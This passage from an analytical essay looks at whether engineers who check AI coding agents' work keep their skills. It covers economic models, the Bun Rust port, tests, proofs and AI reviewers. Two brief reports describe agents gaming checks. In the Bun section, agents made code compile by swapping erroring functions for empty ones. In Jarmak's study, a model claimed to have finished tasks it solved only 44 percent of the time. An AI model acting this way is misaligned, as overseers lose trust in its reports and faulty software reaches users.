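This adds up to 3 hours and 40 minutes. If she has only an hour and a half, she should keep the debugging, because she may have to repair the system herself and doing a task seems to maintain the skill better than rehearsing it. A colleague who approves changes but is never on call should probably spend the time on more seeded faults, with feedback on each, because that job requires finding faults.

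## How much practice is worth paying for, and who pays?

The payment validator's example week included 3 hours and 40 minutes of practice, about 9 percent of a 40-hour week, which she could have spent reviewing more of the agent's changes. Whether the practice is worth that time depends on how much skill it preserves and what that skill will be worth later. Economists and management researchers have begun to model this tradeoff. Nobody has measured the quantities in their models for validators, so a company can't use them to calculate how many hours to set aside. The models are useful mainly for seeing which quantities matter.

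### Two equations for skill

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, treat experience as a stock that grows with learning and shrinks with time:

dS/dt = δ × Te^γ × (Tm + σ × Tsim)^(1−γ) − d × S

- S is a person's experience, and dS/dt is how fast it grows or shrinks.
- Te is the share of her time that goes into formal education.
- Tm is the share that goes into work that companies can measure and therefore automate. For an engineer, this includes writing routine code herself.
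- Tsim is the share that goes into practice done mainly for learning, such as repairing an old bug in a copy of the system.
- σ is how closely simulated practice matches the real thing, from 0 (useless) to 1 (just as good).
- γ is how much theory matters compared with practice, from 0 to 1.
- δ sets the overall speed of learning, and d is the rate at which experience fades.

The equation multiplies education by practice. More courses can therefore make up for some lost practice, but not for losing all of it.

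Caosun and Aral (2026), in *The Augmentation Trap*, use a simpler equation:

dS/dt = κ × [S̄ × (1 − u) − S]

Here S is a person's skill, S̄ is the level she would reach if she always worked unaided, and u is the share of her work that goes to AI. The parameter κ is how fast her skill rises or falls towards its long-run level.

Suppose an engineer's unaided practice falls to a fifth of what it was, while her education stays the same and she gets no simulated practice. Her skill settles where dS/dt is zero. In Caosun and Aral's equation, u is 0.8 and she ends up with 20 percent of her full-practice skill. In Catalini and colleagues' equation, everything except Tm cancels out and she keeps 0.2^(1−γ) of that skill, which is 45 percent if γ is 0.5 and 72 percent if γ is 0.8.

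| Practice, compared with before | Long-run skill, straight line (Caosun and Aral) | Long-run skill, curve with γ = 0.5 (Catalini and colleagues) | Long-run skill, curve with γ = 0.8 (Catalini and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 50% | 50% | 71% | 87% |
| 20% | 20% | 45% | 72% |
| 10% | 10% | 32% | 63% |
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The right amount of practice depends heavily on which column is closest to the truth, and nobody has measured this curve for validators. If the curve is a straight line, a little practice preserves only a little skill. If it looks like the last column, the first tenth of an engineer's old practice preserves almost two thirds of her skill, and most of the other nine tenths would be poor value. An engineer who used to write and debug code for about 18 hours a week would be near the 20 percent row if she followed the example week and everything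 in it counted as practice.

The decline is also gradual. Caosun and Aral mostly set κ to 0.3 per year. At that rate, skill falls halfway to its long-run level in about 2.3 years, and the engineer whose practice falls to a fifth would have 79 percent of her skill after one year and 38 percent after five. They chose that rate as an illustration, and the measured rates of skill loss come from tasks unlike code review.

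### What lost skill does to the cost of checking

Catalini and colleagues also give a formula for the cost of verifying a piece of work:

cost = w(S) × t / S

w(S) is the validator's wage, which depends on her experience S. The t isn't the time she spends reading. It is the time until the truth comes out if nobody foresees it, which is a fraction of a second for code that won't build and perhaps weeks for a double charge that customers have to notice. Until then, somebody is responsible for a fault that nobody has found. Experience lowers the cost because an expert can work out what will happen without waiting for it.

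If wages stay the same, verifying costs about 2.2 times as much when experience falls to 45 percent of its original level, and about 1.4 times as much when it falls to 72 percent. If wages fell in proportion to experience, the cost wouldn't change. Catalini and colleagues worry that experts' wages could instead rise faster than their efficiency, so that companies can no longer afford to have them check.

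The formula treats a validator who has lost experience as more expensive, as if she still always got the right answer eventually. This makes it a poor guide to the important risk that she will take no longer than before and approve the double charge.

Both skill equations also leave out anything a programmer might learn from checking AI's work. In Catalini and colleagues' equation, time spent steering and checking AI adds nothing to her experience. In Caosun and Aral's, handing work to AI always reduces her skill, however closely she reads the result. Caosun and Aral do recommend that programmers review and reshape AI suggestions, but in their model this changes how much her skill is worth without changing how fast she loses it.

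That omission could change the answer. If the engineer in the example carefully checked the agent's share of the work, and this built half as much skill as doing it herself, then on the straight line she would keep 60 percent of her skill instead of 20 percent (0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8). It is still unclear whether reviewing code builds the reviewer's skill, but this may matter more than an extra hour or two of coding.

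### Output now or skill later

Caosun and Aral weigh the loss of skill against what AI adds to output:

y = (1 − u) × S + (α + β × S − c × u) × u

The first part is what the worker produces unaided and the second is what she produces with AI. α is the part of AI's contribution that doesn't depend on who uses it, β is how strongly its contribution grows with the user's skill, and c reduces the gain as she uses it more. (They write γ for c, but it has nothing to do with the γ above.)

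In their example, a manager who expects to stay for three years would have AI do 26 percent of a worker's work. The worker, who is planning a ten-year career, would choose 14 percent. Her long-run skill would be 75 percent of its potential under the manager's choice and 86 percent under her own.

One can work out the effect on output from their equations, with c set to 1, which reproduces the figures they report:

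| Who decides | Output just after adopting AI | Output in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Manager with a three-year horizon | 24% higher than without AI | 6% lower than without AI |
| Worker with a ten-year horizon | 15% higher | 1% lower |

Even the patient worker accepts a small permanent loss, because the early gain is worth more to her. Neither of them has misunderstood anything, so warning managers about skill fade won't necessarily change what they do. Judging managers on what their staff can do several years later would help more. Caosun and Aral compare this to pay schemes that hold back part of an executive's bonus until the results are known.

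They use the term "augmentation trap" only for cases in which the worker would have been better off over her whole career if nobody had adopted AI. In this example, she is not in the trap under the manager's choice, because she ends up better off than without AI, though by less than 1 percent. But that comparison includes only what she produces in this job, and she would be in the trap if her skill also had even a little value to her elsewhere.

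For the first few years, the manager can't tell from output figures whether the long-run effect is good or bad, because output rises either way. To find out, the company would have to test how people perform without AI.

### How expensive do faults have to be?

Caosun and Aral's model has no separate term for the cost of a fault, but a rough calculation shows how that cost would matter. Suppose a validator reviews 2,000 changes a year and 1 percent are faulty. With 3 hours and 40 minutes of practice a week, or 169 hours over a 46-week year, she catches 80 percent of the faults. Without practice, her catch rate slowly drops to 65 percent, at the speed given by κ = 0.3.

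In the long run, practice therefore stops three more faults a year. It pays for itself if the average fault that gets through costs more than 56 hours of work. But someone who stops practising today loses little at first, so the threshold is higher for anyone who looks only a few years ahead:

| Years the decision-maker counts | Threshold if 1 change in 100 is faulty | Threshold if 1 in 1,000 is faulty |
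|---|---|---|
| 1 | 410 hours | 4,100 hours |
| 3 | 165 hours | 1,650 hours |
| 10 | 82 hours | 820 hours |

If practice raised her catch rate by only 5 percentage points instead of 15, all these thresholds would triple. They would fall if the calculation also counted how practice helps her repair the system in an emergency. The inputs are made up, so the exact hours mean nothing, but the differences between the cells are informative. To justify the practice, faults must cost five times as much for a manager who will leave in a year as for one who plans for ten. An agent that makes a tenth as many mistakes raises the threshold tenfold, unless the team uses it to merge ten times as much code.

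If a company gives every validator the same amount of practice, those who check payment software will probably get too little and those who check an internal dashboard too much.

### When better AI makes people worse

Cutting practice a little further each time AI improves can backfire for a company, as Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong (2026) show in *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes*. In their model, workers choose how much effort to put in. Effort moves them up through a series of skill levels, and forgetting moves them back down. When AI helps more, workers put in less effort, so fewer of them reach the top level.

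Better AI can raise output at every skill level and still lower a team's average output if fewer engineers stay skilled. In a made-up example, skilled engineers produce 100 units each, unskilled ones produce 60, and half the team is skilled, so the average is 80. Better AI raises output to 105 for skilled engineers and 63 for unskilled ones, but only a quarter of the team stays skilled, so the average falls to 73.5.

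This doesn't always happen. Aouad and colleagues prove that it does when skills fade quickly enough and extra AI help reduces learning by more than it raises output. They think it is unlikely for basic skills, which people hardly forget, and more likely for advanced or recently learned ones, such as using a new programming library. If they are right, a validator should spend her practice time on the part of the payment system she learned last year rather than on ordinary loops. In the model, workers think only about the present, but the problem can still arise when they plan ahead.

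Another problem arises if an AI tool produces better work when it succeeds but still fails as often as before. People who have to decide on their effort beforehand put in less, so they have less to fall back on when the tool fails. Aouad and colleagues find that average output can drop as a result, depending on how quickly the returns to extra effort and assistance diminish. A company that only tracks the quality of an agent's best work could miss this drop.

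Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026), in *Managing the Human Fallback*, also separate how good AI's work is from how often it works at all. They study workers who are worse at the task than the AI and have to take over when it fails. Unlike the two skill equations, their model counts careful review as something that builds skill. They call the share of the work that goes through a person "engagement", and her skill holds steady when engagement equals

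h = e / (e + l × π)

where e is how fast she loses skill by leaving work to AI, l is how fast she learns, and π is the chance that the AI fails. With e = 0.3 and l = 0.5, values they use in their illustrations, she has to take part in 57 percent of the work if the AI fails 45 percent of the time. If it fails 10 percent of the time, she needs 86 percent, and if it fails 1 percent of the time, 98 percent. Fewer failures give her fewer chances to practise, so she needs to be involved in more of everything else.

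Yet a company has less reason to involve the validator when failures are rare. In the version of the model where workers can't leave, a company that expects more reliable AI never invests more in their skill and often invests less. This adds the company's profit motive to Bainbridge's irony. But the formula doesn't account for practice on past failures. If old bugs and seeded faults can replace the missing failures, the validator may need far less than 98 percent.

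### Who pays for skill that people can take with them?

Practice benefits the engineer as well as the company, because she can take her skill to another employer, which hasn't paid for it. Singh and colleagues recount the economist Gary Becker's classic 1962 argument about this. If training is equally useful everywhere, an employer in a competitive market has to pay the trained worker what she is now worth or lose her to someone who will. The employer gets no return on the training, so it won't pay for it. The worker pays instead, by accepting lower wages while she learns, and earns higher wages afterwards. Employer and worker share the cost only when the training is useful only at that company.

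General programming skill is close to what Becker meant by general training, while familiarity with the shop's payment system is worth little anywhere else. By his argument, the shop should be willing to help pay for time spent learning why the background job exists, but expect engineers to keep up their general debugging skill at their own expense. The two are hard to separate in practice, because an afternoon spent on an old bug from the payment system builds both. The shop can therefore justify paying for that afternoon more easily than for a programming course.

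In Singh and colleagues' model, unlike Becker's, companies can't charge workers for training through lower pay, because they pay a standard wage for each level of skill. Instead, they compete for staff by offering jobs that build skill. If workers can't leave, a company mainly wants someone who can take over when AI fails, and it is cheapest to bring the least skilled up to that standard. If workers can leave, jobs that build skill appeal to those who are already almost as good as the AI, because pay increases are larger at higher skill levels. The company may then give most of the practice to the people who are already the most skilled.

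How much a company invests in its workers' learning depends on how much workers care about learning when they choose a job. If they hardly consider it, companies invest no more than they would if nobody could leave, and usually less, which is another form of Becker's problem. If workers care a lot, a company may invest to attract them.

Even if two companies are identical, one can end up training people and the other hiring them afterwards. In Singh and colleagues' example, the company that doesn't train earns about 3.6 percent more per worker. But the AI in that example fails 72 percent of the time at first and 48 percent later. Few companies would let a coding agent that failed so often write most of their software, so the example shows that free-riding is possible but doesn't establish that it will happen in software development.

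Researchers could test part of this by surveying engineers on whether they would turn down a job in which they only approved an agent's changes. If many would, companies have a reason to offer practice even though some people they train will leave.

### The Missing Junior Loop

Companies used to train future validators unintentionally, because junior engineers learned to judge code by writing the routine code their companies needed. Catalini and colleagues call what happens when AI takes over that work the "Missing Junior Loop". In their equation, Tm falls towards zero for people with little experience, so education has almost no practice to combine with. Each company saves money by automating entry-level work, and some years later there are too few experienced people to check what AI produces.

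Caosun and Aral find a worse outcome for tools that add relatively little to a skilled person's work. Beginners gain most from such a tool, so they use it most and learn least, while experts hardly use it and keep improving. In one of their examples, everyone who starts with less than about a third of full skill ends up with none, and everyone above that threshold reaches their full potential. A short-sighted manager who pushes people to use AI more raises the threshold. The result depends on the settings they chose, but if it holds, a junior needs practice before she gets the tool, and occasional practice later may not be enough.

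Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* applies the same worry to productivity forecasts, which assume that new senior experts will keep arriving to replace today's.

Employment figures fit the first step of the loop. Catrinescu (2026), in *The Capability Transfer*, a working paper, collects them from payroll data, job advertisements and official statistics:

| Measure | Change | Period |
|---|---|---|
| US employment at ages 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI, relative to less exposed jobs | −19% | November 2022 to June 2026 |
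| US software developers aged 22 to 25 | About −20% | Late-2022 peak to September 2025 |
| US advertisements for entry-level jobs | −7.5% | Year to May 2026 |
| US advertisements for senior jobs | +14.7% | Year to May 2026 |
| Young people working in information and communication in the euro area | −18.6% | Early 2023 to early 2026 |
| US employers' hiring plans for 2026 graduates | +5.6% | Spring 2026 survey |

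The causes are disputed. The European Central Bank attributes the weakness in the euro area to a cooling economy and says the evidence doesn't yet support blaming generative AI or remote work specifically. The OECD thinks language models have played a limited role in young people's difficulties. Developers' jobs will also always show a fall if they are measured from a peak. Employers' hiring plans for 2026 graduates improved from the previous autumn, when they planned a cut of 2.4 percent.

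The payroll research by Brynjolfsson and colleagues is the best evidence that AI plays some part. The gap appears in occupations where AI mostly replaces tasks, and experienced workers in the same occupations show nothing comparable. A slowdown could explain the difference in age, because companies that stop hiring mainly shut out the young. It would explain the difference between occupations only if it also happened to hit those exposed to AI harder, which is possible, but AI is a simpler explanation.

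These figures count jobs, not skill, so they don't show whether fewer entry-level jobs lead to a shortage of good validators, which is the second step of the loop. A junior who only approves an agent's changes counts as employed, although she may be learning very little.

Catrinescu's model, which extends Caosun and Aral's to a company with junior and senior staff, shows why a recovery in hiring might not solve the problem. Junior employment falls until around 2027, and the juniors' share of jobs then rises from 58 to 66 percent by 2035, because juniors with AI can do more of the seniors' work at a lower cost. But few of them become seniors, because in the model people can learn senior work only on tasks that AI doesn't cover. The company loses no output until 2032, but the loss reaches 1.5 percent by 2035 and 9 percent by 2050. These dates depend on assumptions such as how fast companies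 adopt AI, so they aren't a reliable forecast. Still, it is plausible that output wouldn't fall for several years, which would give managers little reason to act early.

If junior engineers no longer cover the cost of their practice by writing routine code, somebody has to pay for it directly. Under Becker's argument, juniors would pay for it themselves by accepting lower starting salaries. That would favour people who can afford to earn less, and it only works if juniors expect well-paid senior jobs later. A single company has little reason to pay when its competitors can hire the people it trains, so there is a case for sharing the cost across the industry or with the public.

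### Freelancers bear the cost alone

A freelancer has no employer to share the cost with. If she bills 30 hours a week and gives up 3 hours and 40 minutes of that for practice, she loses about 12 percent of her income. Rajpal (2026) argues in *From Producing to Validating* that freelancers, who learn mainly through client work, are also losing the practice they used to get from it. Clients now produce routine work with AI themselves and pay freelancers less to check and correct it than they used to pay them for original work.

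As machine translation improved, many translators moved from translating texts to correcting machine drafts. Clients paid less for this work, even though correcting a fluent but wrong draft can take more care than translating from scratch. Rajpal expects the same in software, where spotting a plausible bug can take more experience than writing the function.

The discount also undermines Becker's argument. A freelancer can recover the cost of practice only if clients later pay more for a skilled validator than for a careless one. If clients think anyone can check code, they won't pay more, and she would be sensible to skip the practice even if it made her much better at the job. A freelancer who could show clients a catch rate measured by a test might be able to charge more, but the test would cost money too.

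Rajpal's position paper draws on published research and on interviews from an unfinished study. It doesn't measure whether freelancers' skills have declined. Rajpal argues that platforms should provide some of the training that employees get from their companies, and that clients should pay for correction according to the skill it takes. Without either, freelancers would have to pay for a benefit that goes largely to clients and their customers.

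### Could simulators or better AI make practice unnecessary?

Catalini and colleagues answer their own worry by suggesting that the technology that removes routine work can also create realistic exercises, so people could learn in simulations what they used to learn on the job. They think this could be much more efficient than traditional education or waiting for the right problem to come up at work. For example, an engineer could practice on ten simulated payment failures in an afternoon instead of waiting ten years for them to happen at work.

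Their equation, however, caps σ at 1, so an hour in a simulator counts for at most as much as an hour of real work. An engineer whose routine coding has fallen to a fifth of its former level would have to replace all of the lost time to keep her full skill, even in a perfect simulator. With γ = 0.5 and a perfect simulator, simulated practice equal to a tenth of her old coding time would raise her long-run skill from 45 to 55 percent of its full level. If the simulator were half as good as real work, she would reach 50 percent. The equation would have to let σ rise above 1 for exercises that include more failures than a normal working day to capture the efficiency they hope for.

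Simulated practice also has a cost that learning on the job didn't. A junior developer who writes a working retry loop on the job learns something and produces code the company can use. If she writes it in a simulator, AI may make the exercise cheap, but the company still has to pay for her afternoon and get the real loop from an agent.

A stronger argument against paying for practice is that it will be wasted if agents become so reliable that people no longer need to check them. Validators may speed this up, because companies can train the next system on their corrections. Catalini and colleagues call this the "Codifier's Curse". In Caosun and Aral's model, too, some tools are good enough that a company's best choice is to automate the whole job and let the skill disappear.

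Companies have to decide how much practice to provide before they know how good AI will get. Three years of the example week would take about 500 hours per validator. If AI made checking unnecessary by then, the company would have lost that time. If the company instead stopped practice completely and still needed validators after three years, their skill would be down to 41 percent with κ = 0.3, and 2.3 years of full-time unaided work would only bring it back to 70 percent. That is a much bigger loss, unless people relearn faster than they forget.

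Until someone measures how fast validators regain lapsed coding skills, it makes sense to keep some of them in practice. The shop could start with the people responsible for payments, and let coding skills lapse where faults do little harm. If AI then improves more slowly than expected, the shop will still have people who can do the work and teach it to others.

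## Can people validate software without understanding its code?

Programmers already trust a lot of code they never read. They hardly ever inspect the machine code (instructions for the processor) that a compiler produces, and just run the program to see whether it works. If people could trust AI-written code in the same way, validators could stop reading it too, and they would have much less reason to practise coding.

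There is a good case that people can validate software without understanding its code. A shop can check that customers pay only once by running tests or watching real payments, without knowing where the payment key sits in a loop. A formal proof can cover every possible input, which no human reader can do. AI reviewers can read in hours what would take a person months. Human reviewers also don't realistically read everything carefully. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, points out that in a large organisation's code, neither the agent nor the reviewer inspects the whole system.

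### Porting Bun in eleven days

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) gives the most detailed real case. Bun, which Jarred Sumner created, is a toolkit for building, testing and running JavaScript programs, and is downloaded more than 22 million times a month. He had written it in Zig, a language in which programmers have to release memory themselves, and memory mistakes kept causing crashes. In May 2026 he had AI agents translate all 535,496 lines into Rust, whose compiler rejects many such mistakes. He supervised up to 64 agents at a time, and the translation took 11 days and cost about $165,000 at list prices. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year.

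The port added 1,009,272 lines. At 500 lines an hour, one person would need about a year of full-time work to read them once. Sumner relied on several other checks and read only some of the code:

- He had the old program. The agents translated it file by file and kept its structure, so anyone could compare the two versions.
- His team's tests were in a third language, TypeScript, so they worked on both versions. On one Linux system, 60,624 tests made almost 1.4 million individual checks. Sumner merged the port only after every test passed on every platform, and he made sure that the tests were really running.
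- Two AI reviewers examined each change. They saw the change but not the reasoning of the agent that wrote it, and they had instructions to assume it was wrong.
- He read the agents' output throughout, checked that the reviewers were catching differences between the versions, and compared a lot of the old and new code side by side.

Bun isn't an example of validation without understanding, because Sumner did his own reading. At one point he wanted every part of the program to compile, and agents achieved this by replacing functions that had errors with empty ones, which a compiler accepts. Sumner noticed and changed the reviewers' instructions. In *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, Gergely concludes that a port like this needs an engineer who knows the code base very well and an extremely robust test suite. Sumner had both because people had spent years building Bun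 by hand. Naur would have called his knowledge of the code a theory of the program.

### The faults that got through

By 8 July the team knew of 19 regressions, or things the port had broken, and had fixed them all. Most came from lines that look the same in both languages but behave differently. In one place, the Zig code added a file to a list inside a check called an assertion. Zig always runs the code inside an assertion. The Rust compiler removes this kind of assertion from the version that goes to users, so the file never reached the list there, although everything worked in the version developers use for debugging. In another place, an agent had left a temporary value of 64 where the Zig code used 2,048. That cut the number of long file names Bun could handle from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects exceeded the new limit.

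The Bun port has nineteen known regressions, which is few for a million lines, and Sumner lists 128 bugs in the last Zig version that the port fixes. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has run on the port since June, and Sumner says hardly anyone noticed. Willison (2026) independently confirmed that Claude Code included the port. But Claude Code probably uses only some of Bun's features, so its success is weak evidence that the others work.

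Bun 1.4, the first stable release with the port, came out on 20 August, Willison reports. Bun's notes for the next version list 15 faults that were new in 1.4. One made network requests with a time limit of four seconds or less time out too early, which could cause a shop that used such a limit to retry a payment unnecessarily. The notes don't link any of these faults to the port, and 1.4 also added many features, so we can't tell how many belong with the 19. Sumner isn't a neutral judge of the result, because Anthropic owns Bun, employs him and sells the model he used.

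### A prompt is not like a program for a compiler

The Bun port resembles compiling more than most work by coding agents does, because the agents had to preserve the behaviour of a working program. A compiler must likewise preserve what a program means, as defined by the rules of the programming language. If the machine code does something else, the compiler is wrong. The programmer may have asked for the wrong thing, but she can find that mistake in the program she wrote.

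The shop's specification has no such fixed meaning. It requires the agent to resend the payment request if no answer arrives. The agent could follow that instruction by creating one key per order or a new key for every attempt. Compiler faults also tend to come to light because many programmers use the same compiler, whereas only one shop runs this checkout, and the agent may make a different choice next time.

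*AI Can Do Your Homework. Now What?* (Akbar, Challen and colleagues, 2026) reports a related argument from a participant in a workshop for computing teachers. The participant said that people write programs because English is ambiguous, and that AI models are good at guessing what an ambiguous request means. But someone who can't read the code can't check the guess.

Without reading any code, the reviewer can cut the connection to the payment processor and count the charges, but she has to think of testing that case first. If she reads the code, she comes across how it handles a lost connection even if she wasn't looking for it, though she still has to know why it matters.

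### Tests need someone to choose the cases

The online shop's tests all passed because nobody had thought of a payment that succeeds without a response. If an agent writes the tests too, a validator who doesn't read them can't know what they leave out. She also can't rely on the agent's claim that it has finished. Jarmak describes 1,750 runs by four AI models on 50 tasks. One model submitted work in all of its runs, but an independent check found that it had solved the task in only 44 percent of them.

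Tests can also be wrong about the cases they do cover. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems that AI companies have used to compare models, with tests deciding whether each solution is correct. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of these problems that models often failed to solve. At least 59.4 percent of the 138, or about 82 problems, had tests that rejected correct solutions. Those 82 are about 16 percent of the full set, and the audited problems were probably worse than average because OpenAI had picked ones that models failed. A test that rejects correct code does less harm than one that accepts a double charge, but a validator who trusted these tests would have sent back a lot of good work.

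Tests work well without anyone reading the code when people know exactly which failure they are looking for. The software company Prisma had problems with memory that Bun never released, so it ran the same script on the old version and the new Rust port. Memory use passed 900 mebibytes after about 96 rounds on the old version, but peaked at roughly 118 mebibytes over 4,096 rounds on the port. Nobody needed to understand the Rust code to interpret these results. But the script could only detect a problem that Prisma's engineers already knew to look for.

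### A proof can be correct and still miss the double charge

A formal proof shows mathematically that a program has a certain property in every case the proof covers. Suppose an engineer asks for a proof that the shop never charges the same payment key twice:

for every key k, charges(k) ≤ 1

If the payment processor recognises repeated keys, the faulty checkout satisfies this, because a customer who pays three times does so with three different keys. The shop needs a different property:

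for every order o, charges(o) ≤ 1

A validator can choose between these without reading the retry loop, but she has to realise that one order can have several keys. She also has to know which parts of the system the proof covers. If it covers only the checkout, the background job can still resubmit an unpaid order. And if the proof assumes that the processor keeps keys forever, someone has to check whether it does.

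Rust's compiler gives a limited guarantee of this kind. In ordinary Rust code, a program can't use memory that it has already released. In the roughly 4 percent of Bun's Rust code that is in blocks marked "unsafe", programmers have to ensure this themselves. The compiler also doesn't check whether Bun limits the number of file names correctly, so it accepted the wrong value.

### AI reviewers can share blind spots

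Sumner gives examples of nontrivial bugs that his AI reviewers caught. In one, the new code passed memory to a library that would release it later, but Rust was going to release it first. The code compiled and looked plausible. But Sumner doesn't report what share of all bugs the reviewers caught, and neither the reviewers nor the tests caught the known regressions.

A second reviewer helps only with faults that the first one misses. If each reviewer misses a share m of the faults, the share that both miss is

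m² + r × m × (1 − m)

where r is the correlation between their misses, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). Suppose each misses 20 percent:

| Correlation between misses | Faults that both miss, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 12 |
| 1 | 20 |

Sumner's reviewers and the agents that wrote the code were all versions of Claude. Hiding the coding agents' reasoning from the reviewers may keep them from being persuaded to accept a mistake, but it can't help them catch errors that their shared training leads them to miss. A model from another company might catch more of those errors, although models trained on similar code may also miss some of the same ones.

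Agreement between reviewers doesn't show how good they are. Jarmak gives the example of two AI graders that approve everything and therefore always agree. In a less extreme example, two graders both approve 85 items out of 100, both reject 5 and disagree on 10, so they agree 90 percent of the time. But each approves 90 percent of the items, so they would agree on 82 percent even if they chose which ones to approve at random (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1).

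A company needs known bugs to measure how well an AI reviewer finds them. Anthropic used the bugs behind past incidents, and estimated that AI review would have caught about a third of them. People had missed those bugs, so the reviewer might do better on ordinary ones.

Someone also has to decide what happens when the author and the reviewer disagree. A validator who can't read code has no good basis for choosing between two confident explanations. She could ask the reviewer to demonstrate the fault in a running copy of the shop, so she can see the two charges herself. That won't work for some faults, especially those that depend on rare timing.

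### Watching real payments takes time

The shop could release the new checkout to a few customers first and watch what happens. Suppose a fault affects one payment in 10,000, and 500 payments a day go through the new version. After a week, the chance that the fault has occurred at least once is 1 − 0.9999^3500, or about 30 percent. The shop would need about 30,000 payments, or 60 days, to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it.

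Noticing a double charge also requires someone to have set up a count of charges per order, because each payment looks normal by itself and an alarm for failed payments would not go off. Even with the right alarm, a customer has to pay twice before anyone finds out. Discovering a bug only after it affects a customer may be acceptable for a misaligned button, and perhaps for a payment that the shop can refund quickly, but it is less acceptable for software that deletes data.

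### When nobody reads the code

Some people have already stopped reading the code that AI writes for them. Akbar and colleagues describe an online workshop held in July 2026 with 73 participants. One participant had designed a course on reading code that spring, expecting it to be the skill that would last. Six months later, they no longer believed this, after a week in which one AI model wrote code, a second reviewed it, and the first made the corrections, without any person reading it. One of the facilitators had told a model that he would never read a certain code base and that it should organise the code for its own use.

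These accounts show that people can work this way, but not that the software was good. The report doesn't mention what the programs did or whether faults appeared later. A week is also too short to tell whether a team can still change its software a year later.

Another teacher at the workshop had a less encouraging experience. In a systems programming course with 700 students, she graded written explanations of their projects and short demonstration videos instead of the code, and used a script to check that each project compiled. When she finally looked at the code, it was poor and clearly didn't meet the specification. She spotted the problems immediately, but doubted that her teaching assistants could have without considerable training. These were student projects rather than commercial software, but her checks were similar to approving an AI agent's change based on its summary and a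 demonstration.

The workshop's participants disagreed about whether reading code will remain a human skill. Some thought AI might eventually produce software in a form that nobody is meant to read. Others wanted people to keep the skill in case AI tools become unavailable, or because AI may get more expensive and people who understand code will use AI more efficiently. In a separate discussion, most thought students can't critique code properly unless they can write it. The workshop didn't test any of these views, and its volunteers included a disproportionate number of teachers who already believed something had to change.

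### Less control over the design

If validators stop reading code, they will need a better grasp of how the parts of the system fit together. They might gain it by spending more of their time on design, but developers report having less control over the design when they work with AI. In *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience Between Developing Software*, Mali, Leinonen and Edwards (2026) asked 48 people, 33 of them software engineers, to rate 26 statements about their work from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), once for programming with AI and once for programming without it.

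| Statement | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Controls the design and architecture | 4.54 | 3.38 |
| Steps through code with a debugger | 3.92 | 2.69 |
| Breaks large problems into parts before coding | 4.23 | 3.67 |
| Loses track of what code is supposed to do | 2.85 | 3.73 |
| Reviews other developers' pull requests | 3.92 | 3.25 |
| Writes large blocks of original code | 3.44 | 3.52 |
| Finds and fixes bugs | 4.15 | 4.04 |

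Only the first five differences were statistically significant. Surprisingly, people reported writing as much original code as before, but some may have counted code that AI wrote for them. People may also fix as many bugs as before by handing them to AI, which would explain why they use a debugger less.

The average drop across all the statements was larger among the 34 people with at least five years' experience (0.64 points) than among the other 14 (0.10). Experienced people have more memories of programming without AI to compare with, but they may also be more nostalgic about it. These are impressions from a single survey, so they don't show that anyone understands less, but they make it doubtful that developers automatically turn their attention to architecture when AI writes the code.

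### What each method requires people to know

None of these methods works without human knowledge, but they don't all require knowledge of the code:

| Method | What a person still has to decide | Knowledge needed most |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing with an older version | Whether the old behaviour was right, and which differences matter | The domain, and both versions' code where they differ |
| Tests | Which cases to cover and what should happen in each | The domain and the specification |
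| Formal proof | Whether the property is the right one and covers enough of the system | The specification and the architecture |
| AI reviewers | Who is right when they disagree, and what they tend to miss | The code, unless they can demonstrate the fault |
| Live monitoring | What to count, and how much harm to accept while waiting | The domain, then the architecture and code to find the cause |

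Someone who knows the business could probably validate an internal dashboard just by using it. Mistakes would be easy to see and fix. For payments, the same person could require one charge per order and have the shop count charges, which would be more useful than skimming the retry code. But she might never learn of the background job, and she couldn't repair the system if the agent failed to.

The company could therefore divide the work. People who know payments would decide what the software must do, and a smaller number of engineers would stay familiar with the architecture and the riskiest code. Fewer people would then need regular coding practice. The most useful question about the retry, whether a payment can succeed when no response arrives, requires no knowledge of any programming language. The difficulty is that engineers have often learned to ask it by debugging systems where that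 happened.
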